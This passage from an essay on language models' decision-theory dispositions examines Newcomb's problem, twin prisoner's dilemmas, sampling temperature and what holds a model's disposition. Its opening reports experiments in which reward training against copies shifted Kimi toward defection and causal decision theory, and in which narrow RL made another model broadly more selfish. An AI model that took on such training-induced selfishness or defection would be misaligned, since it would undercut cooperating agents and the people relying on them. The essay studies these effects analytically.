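For example, suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and the temptation is 2 points. Each cooperator averages 7/15, or about 0.47, and each defector averages 24/15, or 1.6. Subtracting the group average of 0.75 gives cooperators −0.28 and defectors +0.85. The researchers trained a small set of added weights this way for 70 steps, until the results stopped changing. In their sample answers to the market-stall prompt, the model held its price at steps 1 and 35 because its copy would reach the same conclusion. The answer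 at step 70 still mentioned that the other vendor was a copy, but the model cut its price sharply because that paid more whatever the other vendor did.

With a temptation of 2 points, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating against any fixed opponent, but the average payoff between copies equals *c*. The trained model would therefore score higher than the original against the same opponent, but lower against copies of itself than the original does against its own. This would explain why average reward fell during training, which one commenter took as a sign of a broken algorithm.

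The researchers asked Kimi an open-ended question about which decision theory is correct. Across 1,000 samples, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On the question that mentions the LessWrong survey, the share of answers favouring CDT rose from 11.8% to 25.4% (253 of 998). Of 130 attitude questions in DTBench, Kimi switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24, and switched in the opposite direction on 2.

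### Other explanations for the change

Training may have taught Kimi to defect without teaching it CDT. One commenter who prefers functional decision theory thought it would probably recommend defecting in these games too, as EDT does for an agent that knows its *c* precisely. On this view, Kimi may have moved towards CDT because texts about prisoner's dilemmas associate defection with CDT.

Training could also have made the model more selfish in general. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent, and it became more selfish in other tests of social preferences. Selfishness doesn't fully explain Kimi's results, because 7 of the 24 changed answers involved predictors, and taking two boxes isn't more selfish than taking one. A loss of ability is also unlikely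 to explain them, since performance on DTBench's capability questions barely changed.

The main comparison is between one trained model and its original version, though an earlier exploratory run gave broadly similar results. Training another copy on the same prompts with joint reward would be a useful control. If that copy moved away from CDT, the reward rule would be a more likely cause of the first model's change than exposure to many prisoner's dilemmas.

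Another commenter doubted that such questions reveal any single preference, since a model can produce many characters and may give users the answers they expect. This can't easily explain why answers to identical questions changed after training, but some of the results do depend heavily on wording. Before training, none of Kimi's answers described cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma as irrational. After training, 18 of 20 did. But when the question was whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, all 20 answers were no both before and after training.

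The training seems to have changed how often Kimi gave each verdict more than it changed the arguments behind them. An earlier trained version had dismissed LessWrong users as amateurs, but the original model sometimes made similar remarks, usually in runs that favoured CDT. Among runs with the same verdict, the researchers found no clear change in attitude towards LessWrong, though their sample may have been too small to detect one. Even after training, about three quarters of the runs on the survey question did not favour CDT. DTBench showed no change on that question because it used only the first sample, which favoured EDT before and after training.

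### Training that keeps cooperation

The researchers don't expect developers to train commercial models on such obvious twin dilemmas, and they have no good estimate of the effect's size in ordinary multi-agent training. Developers may also give teams of agents a joint reward.

Individual rewards can support cooperation when agents interact repeatedly. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) report in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that models trained against varied partners learned to cooperate because each could adapt to the other within an episode. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), ordinary training in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection. Training ended in cooperation when one agent learned to influence the other's learning, but the researchers had also changed that agent's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. Even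 causal decision theory can favour cooperating in both studies, because an agent's action can affect what its partner does later, whereas two simultaneous draws cannot affect each other.

A grader's reasoning can also change what training rewards. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that seek a high score from an overseer who grades each action by its expected value. If the overseer uses EDT, doesn't know *p*, and grades the draw before anyone opens the box, a one-box draw can score higher than a two-box draw.

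The Kimi note suggests training a model to choose the policy it would want all its copies to follow. With a temptation of 2 points, that policy is to cooperate every time, which leaves no defecting draws to reinforce. Raising the temptation to 4 points changes the average payoff to 3*c* − 2*c*², where *c* is the probability of cooperating, and this is highest at *c* = 0.75. At 10 points, as in some of the actual prompts, the best *c* is 9/16. A model following either of these mixed policies sometimes defects, and training would then reinforce the defecting draws until it always defected.

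The note's proposed remedy is an external source of randomness, such as a random-number tool. If the model always requested a number and followed it, the network would make the same choices in cooperating and defecting runs, and only the number would differ. Rewarding the defecting runs would then not change the network. But if some runs skipped the tool and defected, they would score above average, and training would make them more common.

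## How temperature and the number of draws change the reported disposition

An evaluator usually has to estimate a trained model's *p* from a limited number of answers. How much they can learn from those answers depends on the sampler settings and on how many times they ran each prompt.

### What a count of answers supports

A greedy answer is only one of the texts the model could write. It gives no estimate of *p* at other temperatures, and running it again only checks for rounding differences. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero may not know whether the decoding was strictly greedy, since Hydari and Iqbal describe the usual treatment of that setting as "greedy or near-greedy".

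One draw at a positive temperature also gives little information about *p*, the model's probability of taking one box. A model with *p* = 0.05 takes one box in 1 of 20 draws on average, so a single one-box answer rules out only values of *p* below 0.05 at 95% confidence.

Repeated draws with new random numbers estimate *p* for one prompt at one setting. Eight one-box draws in ten give a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.97. A model with *p* at the lower end would produce eight or more one-box draws only 2.5% of the time, and a model with *p* at the upper end would produce eight or fewer just as rarely. The interval includes 0.5, so these ten draws don't even establish that the model usually takes one box.

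| One-box draws | 95% interval for *p* |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

Unanimous results also don't rule out a small chance of a different answer. If a model takes two boxes with probability *u*, the chance of seeing no two-box answer in *n* draws is (1 − *u*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *u* is about 3/*n*, so a model that never takes two boxes in 100 draws might still do so about 3% of the time. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which named functional decision theory in all 100 of their runs.

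These calculations assume independent draws. A hundred runs with the same seed count as one draw, and answers within one conversation can depend on each other. The reported share also depends on whether unusable replies are counted, and *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) found that these become more frequent at higher temperatures. If 72 of 100 replies are one-box, 18 are two-box and 10 break the required format, the one-box share is 80% of valid replies but 72% of all replies.

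### One answer per model

Some of the best-known results on Newcomb's problem come from informal tests with very few draws. In June 2025, one tester posed the problem to several leading models, and all of them chose one box. A reader who tried some other models warned that each model had been sampled only once. Another reader had asked DeepSeek R1 twice whether a priori knowledge exists, and it answered yes the first time and no the second.

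The early-2026 test of seven models, all of which took one box at the usual stakes, also relied mainly on single answers. The tester seems to have used ordinary chat apps, which don't let users set a temperature, and called the work exploratory, saying it would ideally include thousands of runs per model.

Seven unanimous answers do support a claim about the models' average *p*. If that average is *m*, the chance that all seven take one box is at most *m*⁷, which is below 5% when *m* is less than 0.65. So the average is probably above 0.65, but any one of the seven could still take two boxes in most draws.

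The tester also asked for confidence levels, and DeepSeek gave 70% for one-boxing. That figure isn't an estimate of *p*, because a model could be 70% confident that one-boxing is right and still take one box every time. The models in earlier experiments did something similar when told to randomise, nearly always giving the more likely answer.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe the same problem when building tests for methods that predict a model's output from part of its reasoning. Suppose a model must name a random number from 1 to 100, and the method must predict whether it will be 50 or less. One run gives a clear label, but another run from the same partial reasoning might give the opposite one.

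### The decision-theory benchmark

DTBench, a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, offers a more systematic test. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reports scores on the benchmark, it has 407 capability questions with correct answers and 130 attitude questions without them. The attitude score is the share of answers that match EDT's recommendation. The published runs use each lab's default sampling settings with maximum reasoning effort, so the temperature may differ between models.

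A companion measure, the Conceptual Reasoning Index, does come with an error estimate. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the top model, Claude Opus 5, a score of 73.6 with a 95% interval of ±2.1. But the index excludes the attitude questions. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, the researchers used Opus 5's answer instead, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 5's performance.

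One draw per question can be enough to estimate an average. Across 130 questions, the standard error from sampling is at most 4.4 percentage points with one draw each and 2 points with five. A single draw is much less informative about an individual question. On the question about the LessWrong survey, training raised the share of Kimi's answers that favoured CDT from 11.8% to 25.4%. An evaluator with one draw from before training and one from after would see a switch to CDT 22% of the time, a switch away from it 9% of the time and no change 69% of the time. Kimi's switches across the whole benchmark were almost all towards CDT, which is still good evidence of an overall shift but doesn't show which questions training actually affected.

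Random answers can also distort comparisons between models. The 2024 study found that models with a better understanding of decision theory agreed with EDT more often. This could be because all the models had the same leaning and the weaker ones expressed it less reliably. To check, the researchers matched attitude questions with capability questions about the same scenario. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood the scenario, so unreliable answers probably don't explain the whole trend.

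Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same finding for newer models. Agreement with EDT also rose with the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. The decision-theory section doesn't give the temperature or the number of runs, so readers can't judge how much of a small difference in attitude is noise. The capability summary does specify default sampling settings and an average of five trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, has no decision-theory section.

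The earlier card also examines 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory (FDT) or a related theory would recommend. In 12 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and disagreed with EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in ten of those. Anthropic suggests that the models may be moving towards FDT, which usually gives the same answer as EDT on this dataset. Ten out of 12 would give a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.98 if the transcripts were draws on one prompt, but transcripts from different questions don't share a single *p*. In one of the 12, the model recognised the published paper that the problem came from and recalled its answer. More draws on that prompt would reduce the sampling error, but they wouldn't show whether the model preferred the answer or only remembered it.

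Extra runs can change a model's reported disposition, as a follow-up on Claude Opus 4.7 shows. After a single run, DTBench's creators listed eight questions on which the model disagreed with EDT. Emery Cooper later posted results from more runs, listing 17 questions on which it didn't fully agree with EDT. Cooper set aside another 16 because the answers depend on more than a preference between theories. One of these is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn CDT-like behaviour. Opus 4.7 answered no in all four runs, which counts as the CDT answer.

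The count could rise from eight to 17 without any change in the model. If the model gives EDT's answer to a question 75% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one disagreement is 25% with one run and 68% with four.

### A temperature setting does not measure randomness

Two evaluators can both use *T* = 1 and see very different amounts of variation, because variation also depends on how far apart the network's scores are. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu studied this with every model at *T* = 1. They told a model how many heads had come up in ten coin flips and asked it to predict the number in 100. They then simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate, showed the model the result and repeated the process.

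Earlier researchers used this kind of loop to infer what a model believes about coins. The results piled up at all heads and all tails, as if the model expected every coin to be completely biased. Cui and Yu show that a model with no such belief could produce the same pattern by always repeating the rate it was shown, such as predicting 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten. The researchers' simulated flips, which are the only source of randomness, then move the rate around until it reaches all heads or all tails, where it stays. The expected number of heads doesn't change from round to round, so a sequence that starts with seven heads in ten ends at all heads 70% of the time.

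A model that sampled its predictions from a fixed set of beliefs would eventually produce the same distribution wherever the sequence started. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B produced consistent distributions from different starting points, but GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point, as expected if its answers were nearly deterministic. When the question was about life expectancy, all the models produced consistent distributions, including GPT-4o-mini. The same model can therefore seem nearly deterministic on one question and random on another, even at the same temperature.

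But the test is indirect. A model whose predictions varied randomly around the observed rate would also end at all heads 70% of the time, as long as it always predicted 0 after seeing no heads and 100 after seeing only heads. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers would measure the randomness directly.

Later studies have done this, and often found little variation at ordinary temperatures. GPT-4o, for example, made the same choice all 200 times when told to split its choices 70/30. Changing the temperature may also make little difference. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* found mostly minor changes across temperatures, with GPT models especially stable. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated its main experiment at temperature zero in the models that allowed it, and most findings matched those at *T* =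 1. The exception was Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Its behaviour became more repetitive, and its learning scores split into two clusters, though their average stayed close to the human average. All the variation at temperature zero came from the experiment's ten versions of the input.

### Ways of reporting the draws

Evaluators can summarise the same draws in several ways, which support different claims.

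| What the evaluator reports | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Which action is probably more common for this prompt and setting | Whether *p* is close to 0.5 or to 1 |
| All frequencies for one prompt | An estimate of *p* for this prompt and setting, with an interval | Whether another wording would change *p* |
| Frequencies for each of several wordings | The average *p* and how much it varies with wording | Whether another temperature would change the result |
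| Frequencies at several temperatures | How *p* responds to the sampler | Whether other wordings respond in the same way |

A majority answer can hide large differences in how often models one-box. With 11 draws, a model with *p* = 0.8 would be labeled a one-boxer 99% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.6 would be labeled a one-boxer 75% of the time. The label is enough for a predictor who only needs to bet on the likelier action, but not for anyone calculating the average payoff against a predictor who uses a fresh draw.

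Full frequencies solve that problem for one prompt. A general claim about how the model handles Newcomb's problem requires testing several wordings, and extra draws can't replace them. Suppose an evaluator picks ten wordings at random and runs each 100 times. The model always takes one box on eight of the wordings and always takes both boxes on the other two. Treated as 1,000 independent draws, these results would give an interval of 0.77 to 0.82 for the average *p*. But all 100 draws for each wording agree, so each wording counts as only one observation, and the right interval is the one for ten draws, 0.44 to 0.97.

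A temperature curve requires measurements at several settings. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a study of how decoding temperature affects reliability, used 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. For the three-openings model, those settings would give values of *p* of 0, 0.10, 0.53 and 0.60, enough to show that the majority switches between 0.1 and 0.5. Roughly 1,100 draws at *T* = 0.5 would give an even chance of showing that *p* is above one half at that setting.

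Truncation can distort the curve by removing the rarer action. As Foster explains, disabling top-*p* and top-*k* keeps the full distribution, so *T* = 1 without truncation is a natural reference point. Commercial interfaces don't always allow these settings. Temperature scales often run from 0 to 2, but *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* notes that Claude models stop at 1, and some newer interfaces offer no temperature setting.

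### What the deployer contributes

The deployer, the person or company that puts a model to use, often chooses the temperature. Suppose a deployer raises it from 0.5 to 1 in the single-token version of the running example. The network and prompt stay the same, but *p* falls from 0.94 to 0.8. The average payoff falls by about $141,000 against a predictor who uses one fresh draw, and rises by $141 against one who bets on the more likely action. Either change is attributable to the deployer, who changed only the temperature.

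The effects of the temperature and the network on *p* each depend on the other, so no fixed share of *p* can be attributed to the deployer. If the network's score for "one" were 14 higher than its score for "two", for example, the same change in temperature would have almost no effect.

If the model reasons before answering, the deployer's choice of temperature can even determine which action is more common, as in the three-openings model. The deployer's choice of reasoning effort may also change the disposition. Effort affected agreement with EDT in Anthropic's results, although DTBench's creators found the pattern too noisy to interpret in the most recent models.

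Causing a probability is also different from choosing it. A deployer who sets *T* = 1 to make the model's writing less repetitive has probably never considered Newcomb's problem, and so hasn't chosen to take two boxes in 20% of runs. If the deployer had measured how *p* changes with temperature and picked the setting that gives *p* = 0.8, the deployer would have chosen a mixed strategy, even if the model hadn't. The same distinction applies to a provider that fixes the temperature.

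No temperature is best for every problem. In the single-token example, greedy decoding wins the full $1,000,000 against a predictor who uses a fresh draw, but it always fails in the two-door problem. A deployer who has to pick one temperature before knowing which problems the model will face will get worse results on some of them than another temperature would have given.

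## Four answers to what holds the disposition

Suppose two models each take one box in 80% of draws on the same prompt and at the same settings. In the *decisive model*, the reasoning in every draw reaches a firm conclusion. In 80% of draws it follows EDT and the model takes one box, and in 20% it follows CDT and the model takes both. In the *undecided model*, the reasoning in every draw covers the arguments on both sides and reaches no conclusion. The network then gives "one" a probability of 0.8 and "two" a probability of 0.2, and the sampler picks the last token. Real models can resemble the decisive one. In Foster's games, Claude Haiku 5.5 split its choices about 80/20, yet the runs Foster read all gave a reason for one definite action.

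A predictor who reads only *p* can't tell the two models apart. The difference appears when somebody keeps a run's reasoning and changes what happens at the last token. Just before that token, *q*(*t*), the chance that the run will end with the model taking one box, is close to 0 or 1 in the decisive model but still 0.8 in the undecided one.

| Test | Decisive model | Undecided model |
|---|---|---|
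| Share of draws that take one box | 80% | 80% |
| Average payoff against a predictor who uses a fresh draw | $800,200 | $800,200 |
| Redraw only the last token: how often the action stays the same | Nearly 100% | 68% |
| Sample the reasoning, then always take the likeliest last token: share of one-box draws | 80% | 100% |
| Average payoff against a predictor who foresees everything except the last token, and bets on the likelier action | $800,200 | $1,000,200 |

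In the last row, the predictor knows what each run of the decisive model will do, so it fills the box 80% of the time. It can't foresee the undecided model's action, so it guesses that the model will take one box and fills the box every time. The undecided model earns $200,000 more on average, even though both models have the same *p*.

The models may also behave differently on other prompts. If a new prompt said that the predictor was right only half the time, the decisive model's evidential draws would calculate an expected value of $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. They would switch to two boxes, and *p* would fall to 0. The undecided model's *p* on that prompt can't be inferred from its 0.8 on this one. Two models can therefore have the same disposition in one situation but differ across a range of situations.

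Training would also affect the two models differently. Suppose it rewards samples that take one box. In the undecided model, the reasoning makes no difference to the reward, so on average training reinforces only the last token. In the decisive model, the reasoning has already made the last token nearly certain, so training reinforces the evidential arguments, which the model might then use in other problems.

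### People who choose inconsistently

People also make different choices in what looks like the same situation. Economists often describe this with a random-utility model, which adds noise to the value of each option:

utility of option *i* = *v*ᵢ + εᵢ

The person takes the option with the highest total of value plus noise. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, this is the same calculation as Gumbel-max sampling at *T* = 1, so someone with fixed values could still take one box 80% of the time.

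The 80% figure fits two interpretations of the noise. The noise may be a momentary fluctuation in the person, who could have chosen differently with the same reasons in mind, as in the undecided model. Or it may stand for whatever the economist can't observe, in which case each choice could follow from definite reasons that vary from one occasion to the next, as in the decisive model.

In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz describes a harder case, in which two agents perform the same calculations. A diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which the diner likes less than Xi'an noodles. The diner now orders the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have documented many such reversals, which seem irrational because an option the diner won't choose shouldn't affect the ranking of the other two.

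One explanation, adapted from work by Howes and colleagues, is that the diner has fixed, consistent preferences but can consult them only through noisy samples. The Lanzhou noodles give the diner a hint that the Xi'an noodles are fairly good. The diner's preferences are then rational, but a choice may not match them. The other explanation, adapted from Icard's account of belief, is that the preference is the disposition to produce such samples. Every choice then expresses the diner's preferences, but those preferences no longer form a consistent ranking.

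Aronowitz doubts that decision theory or brain research can decide between these accounts. Decision theory specifies what an ideal agent would choose, not how its parts work, and nobody has said what would make a pattern in the brain count as a preference. Simplicity helps only at the extremes, where hidden fixed preferences better explain almost consistent choices and dispositions to sample better explain erratic ones.

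Researchers can inspect a language model much more closely than a brain, but this may not settle the matter either. In the undecided model, the network's output just before the last token contains the number 0.8. That number could represent a preference for one box or a failure to form a preference. In the decisive model, 0.8 may not appear anywhere. Icard compares such cases to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box represents the curve.

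### The probabilities

The argument for locating the disposition in the action distribution is that the distribution lasts. Each draw ends, but the probabilities remain until somebody changes the network, the prompt or the settings. Predictors base their forecasts on these probabilities, and training changes them and discards the draws. This answer fits the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein's distinction between a model's lasting representations, which would be in its weights, and those active at a given moment, which would be in its response to a prompt. The lasting ones are like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France.

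Some supporters of this answer don't think models have minds. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, the economists Cook, Modig and colleagues deny that language models want anything, but study the tendencies "similar to preferences" that training instils.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider the *model-persona view*, which does involve a mind. On this view, the mind is the set of mechanisms in the network that shape behaviour while one persona is active. A persona, in their sense, is a stable character that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. All conversations with that persona would then involve the same mind, so ten draws would have a single chooser. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that personas have a fairly simple structure. When researchers had three models play 275 characters, 4 to 19 dimensions of the networks' activity accounted for 70% of the variation.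 But the same persona can still give different answers. The helpful assistant could take one box in eight of the ten runs and both boxes in the other two.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message, and ask which response policy would be best overall. Such a policy covers many possible senders, whereas the action distribution covers the replies a model might give to a single prompt. A run that follows this advice can choose the policy it thinks best, but can't make other runs choose the same one. In the decisive model, eight runs would choose a policy of taking one box and two would choose the opposite. Anthropic also generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, which leaves much of the decision to each run.

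The distribution can be the disposition even though it never does anything, because dispositions in general don't act. When a fragile glass breaks, it is the glass that breaks, not its fragility. But this inactivity does count against calling the distribution a decision, since taking a box is an event at a particular moment and a probability of 0.8 is not. Zollman's definition of a mixed strategy also counts against it, since neither model need contain a preference for an 80% chance over certainty.

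Changes of wording cause more trouble. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that people are talking to the model itself. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one of his reasons is that a model behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. His other reasons are that a model is an abstract object, which need not exist in the world, and that it doesn't change during a conversation.

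A supporter could reply that the disposition is a rule giving a value of *p* for every wording. Such a rule exists, but it may not justify a simple label such as "one-boxer, four times out of five", because *p* can average 80% and still vary widely between wordings.

On this answer, whether the decisive and undecided models have the same disposition depends on which probabilities count. The two models are equally likely to take one box, but they differ in how likely they are to write particular texts, because only the decisive model's runs contain firm conclusions.

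### The run that acts

Both the weighing of reasons and the action happen in individual runs. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a view of this kind as one response to the worry that models are too unstable to have beliefs and desires. Each session might produce a different agent, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another instance wrote the day before. Their other suggestion is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the varied behaviour, and that would favour the distribution. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people are talking to a quasi-agent, a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread. If each run is a separate conversation, ten runs of Newcomb's problem would involve ten quasi-agents.

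The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected to contain a lasting mind. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this leaves out the network's attention mechanism. The network stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and later steps are connected to earlier ones by retrieving them. They count 64,000 of these connections for each new prediction when Llama 3 70B has 100 earlier tokens to draw on.

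Some of what the connections carry resembles an intention. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written any of the new line. Later steps retrieved this activity, and the line ended with "rabbit".

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to speak of itself as conscious. They altered the stored results from the model's earlier replies and left the words unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a language model all ten times after it. On twelve other questions, its average score on a scale from 0 (ordinary assistant) to 9 (fully in the conscious character) fell from 5.5 to 2.1. A run's stored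 results can therefore change what it does next, so in one sense a run could have a disposition of its own.

However, that disposition can be recreated outside the run. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the stored results from the transcript almost exactly. Anyone could do the same with a run of the decisive model by copying its reasoning into a new conversation. So the run's disposition is also a set of probabilities, but one that depends on the run's text as well as the prompt.

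On this answer, the decisive and undecided models are very different. Of ten typical runs of the decisive model, eight are disposed to take one box and two are disposed to take both. An evaluator could check this by testing whether each run reasons the same way about a further problem, such as the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ten runs of the undecided model all lean slightly towards one box, and differ only in which answer the sampler picked after the network had finished computing.

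A run can have a disposition even though it exists for only a few hundred words, just as a soap bubble is fragile even if it lasts only a second. The bigger problem is that a run has the same network, prompt and settings as all the other runs, so only the random numbers explain why this one took both boxes.

### Replaying the choice

Peter van Inwagen raised a similar problem for human freedom. Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* sets out the argument with an agent named Alice, who is deciding whether to lie. Neither the past nor the laws of physics determine what she will do, and she lies. God then returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets it run again thousands of times. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and the share of lies settles at 30%. She therefore had a 30% chance of lying the first time. If so, whether she lied was a matter of chance, and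 van Inwagen concludes that she didn't lie freely.

Buchak objects that the share of lies may never settle. The law of large numbers applies only to events that already have a definite probability, and the argument is supposed to establish that Alice's choice has one. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90 and tell the truth in the next 900. If that pattern continued, the share of lies would swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever.

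This defence doesn't work for a language model. An engineer can carry out the replay by sending the same prompt with new random numbers, and the sampler's formula gives each action a definite probability, apart from rounding. The remaining question is whether an act with a definite probability can be free. Buchak lists several philosophers who think it can. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo sides with van Inwagen, arguing that believers in undetermined free choice can't plausibly distinguish it from an openly randomised outcome.

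One way to make that distinction is to start the replay later. From the original prompt, both models take one box in 80% of replays. From just before the last token, the undecided model still does so 80% of the time, but the decisive model repeats its original action. In the decisive model, chance determines which argument the run writes, and that argument determines the action. People are often in a similar position, because a relevant consideration may or may not occur to them in time. A defender of Shabo's view could answer that the run had no control over which argument it wrote, so the luck just comes earlier.

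If van Inwagen's argument works for language models, it shows that nothing in the process chooses freely. It doesn't show that the distribution makes the decision, any more than a coin's bias chooses heads.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. For Keshet, moral responsibility requires an agent whose thoughts mean something to it and who can regard its actions as its own. Random sampling makes a model's output less predictable, but it doesn't make the model the author of that output. Keshet thinks written reasoning doesn't make it the author either, because the model produces that reasoning by the same statistical process. For example, a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no means of reconciling the two. By this standard, neither the decisive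 model nor the undecided model chooses anything.

The example about promises is better evidence against a single chooser behind all the runs than against each run as a chooser, since two people can disagree about promises without either being inconsistent. Keshet's description of training also leaves out reinforcement learning. It treats sampling as happening only after training, whereas many reasoning models learn from rewards for their own samples. In any case, Keshet's subject is moral responsibility, which requires much more than a disposition. A thermostat, for example, is disposed to switch on the heating but isn't morally responsible for doing so.

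### The probabilities with their settings

The main reason for locating the disposition in the network and sampler together is that *p* depends on both. Beckers's claim that different settings amount to different models points towards this answer. So does *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which translates a general description of an agent, such as "privacy-focused data analyst", into requirements for things such as the system prompt, memory contents, tool outputs and policy parameters. If "one-boxer" works the same way, it describes a configured system, including its temperature.

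Aronowitz's account of noise and bias gives this answer some support. Random noise averages out over many samples, but some biases remain. The more a sampling method biases the results, the less the underlying distribution can explain by itself. For example, if truncation removed the undecided model's two-box answer, the model would always one-box, and the network's 0.8 probability of one-boxing would not be enough to explain why.

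This answer makes the deployer's choices part of the agent. If a deployer lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halfway through a conversation, a new agent would replace the old one. That seems wrong, since people don't become someone else when they drink coffee. It would also be awkward for the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which asks how to tell AI agents apart for purposes of liability, compares the task to psychological theories of personal identity. It points out that an entity with radically unstable goals, beliefs or memories won't act rationally to bring anything about. Under a test based on stable goals, changing the temperature would create a new agent only if it changed the goals.

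A supporter could instead treat the settings as circumstances, like the hot water that makes sugar dissolve faster without being part of the sugar. The disposition would then be a rule that gives a value of *p* for every combination of prompt and settings. The deployer would supply the settings, as the user supplies the prompt, and neither the settings nor the prompt would be part of the agent. This reply is sensible, but it gives up the claim that the settings hold part of the disposition, which makes it the first answer with one more condition.

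The argument from what determines behaviour also doesn't explain why the agent should include the temperature but not the seed. The seed fixes the draw, so if it were part of the agent, no agent would have a *p* of 0.8. The best reason to leave the seed out is practical. A deployer usually keeps the same temperature for many runs, while the seed changes with each run, so a description that includes the temperature stays useful for longer.

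### Whatever explains the behaviour best

If usefulness decides where to draw the line, there may be no deeper fact about what holds the disposition. Interpretationism, a theory of mind that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, allows for this. It says that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever is going on inside. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise attributes agency to an AI system to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had mental states such as beliefs and goals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside a network are too fragile to rely on without behavioural evidence.

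Different purposes call for different explanations. A predictor filling a box needs *p*. Someone reading a transcript to find out why a run took both boxes needs that run's argument, and a deployer choosing a temperature needs to know how the network and sampler work together. Each could correctly call a different thing "the one-boxer". Beckmann and Butlin accept that no single answer may turn out to be clearly correct, and they cite a proposal by Jones and colleagues that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts.

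This answer needn't be sceptical, since an interpretationist can hold that behaving in the right way is enough for having a real desire. Keeling and Street (2026) defend a realist view of this sort about the characters that models simulate, against Birch's claim that such characters exist only in the user's imagination. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss a more sceptical possibility, that models are playing roles. For example, a model might describe its heart racing before a speech even though it has no heart, so it may be behaving like a nervous speaker without being one. If the decisive model is playing roles, it plays an evidential theorist in eight runs and a causal theorist in two, and the network itself is neither kind of theorist.

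A good explanation should cover more than how often a model makes one choice. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* inferred models' preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes, then set out to test whether the preferred outcomes worked as incentives. It used writing tasks, such as grant abstracts, on which a forceful instruction had already improved the models' work. A similar study of Newcomb's problem could test whether a model that usually takes one box also cooperates with copies of itself and still takes one box when the prizes change.

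But an explanation that depends on the observer's purpose may also depend on what the observer can see. If a provider hides the reasoning, users have no grounds for distinguishing the decisive model from the undecided one. Yet hiding text surely doesn't give the two models the same disposition. An interpretationist can reply that the best explanation has to cover everything a model *would* do, including how it would respond if someone redrew its last token. The models then differ whether or not anyone can tell. This is a good reply, but it relies on facts about the network's probabilities that don't depend on the observer's purpose.

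Those facts also matter when the purpose stays the same. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the two-box runs are errors that training should remove. In the undecided model, they differ from the other runs only by chance, so there is no mistaken argument to correct. Each two-box run in the decisive model rests on an argument that many philosophers accept, so a developer who trains that argument away takes a side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem.
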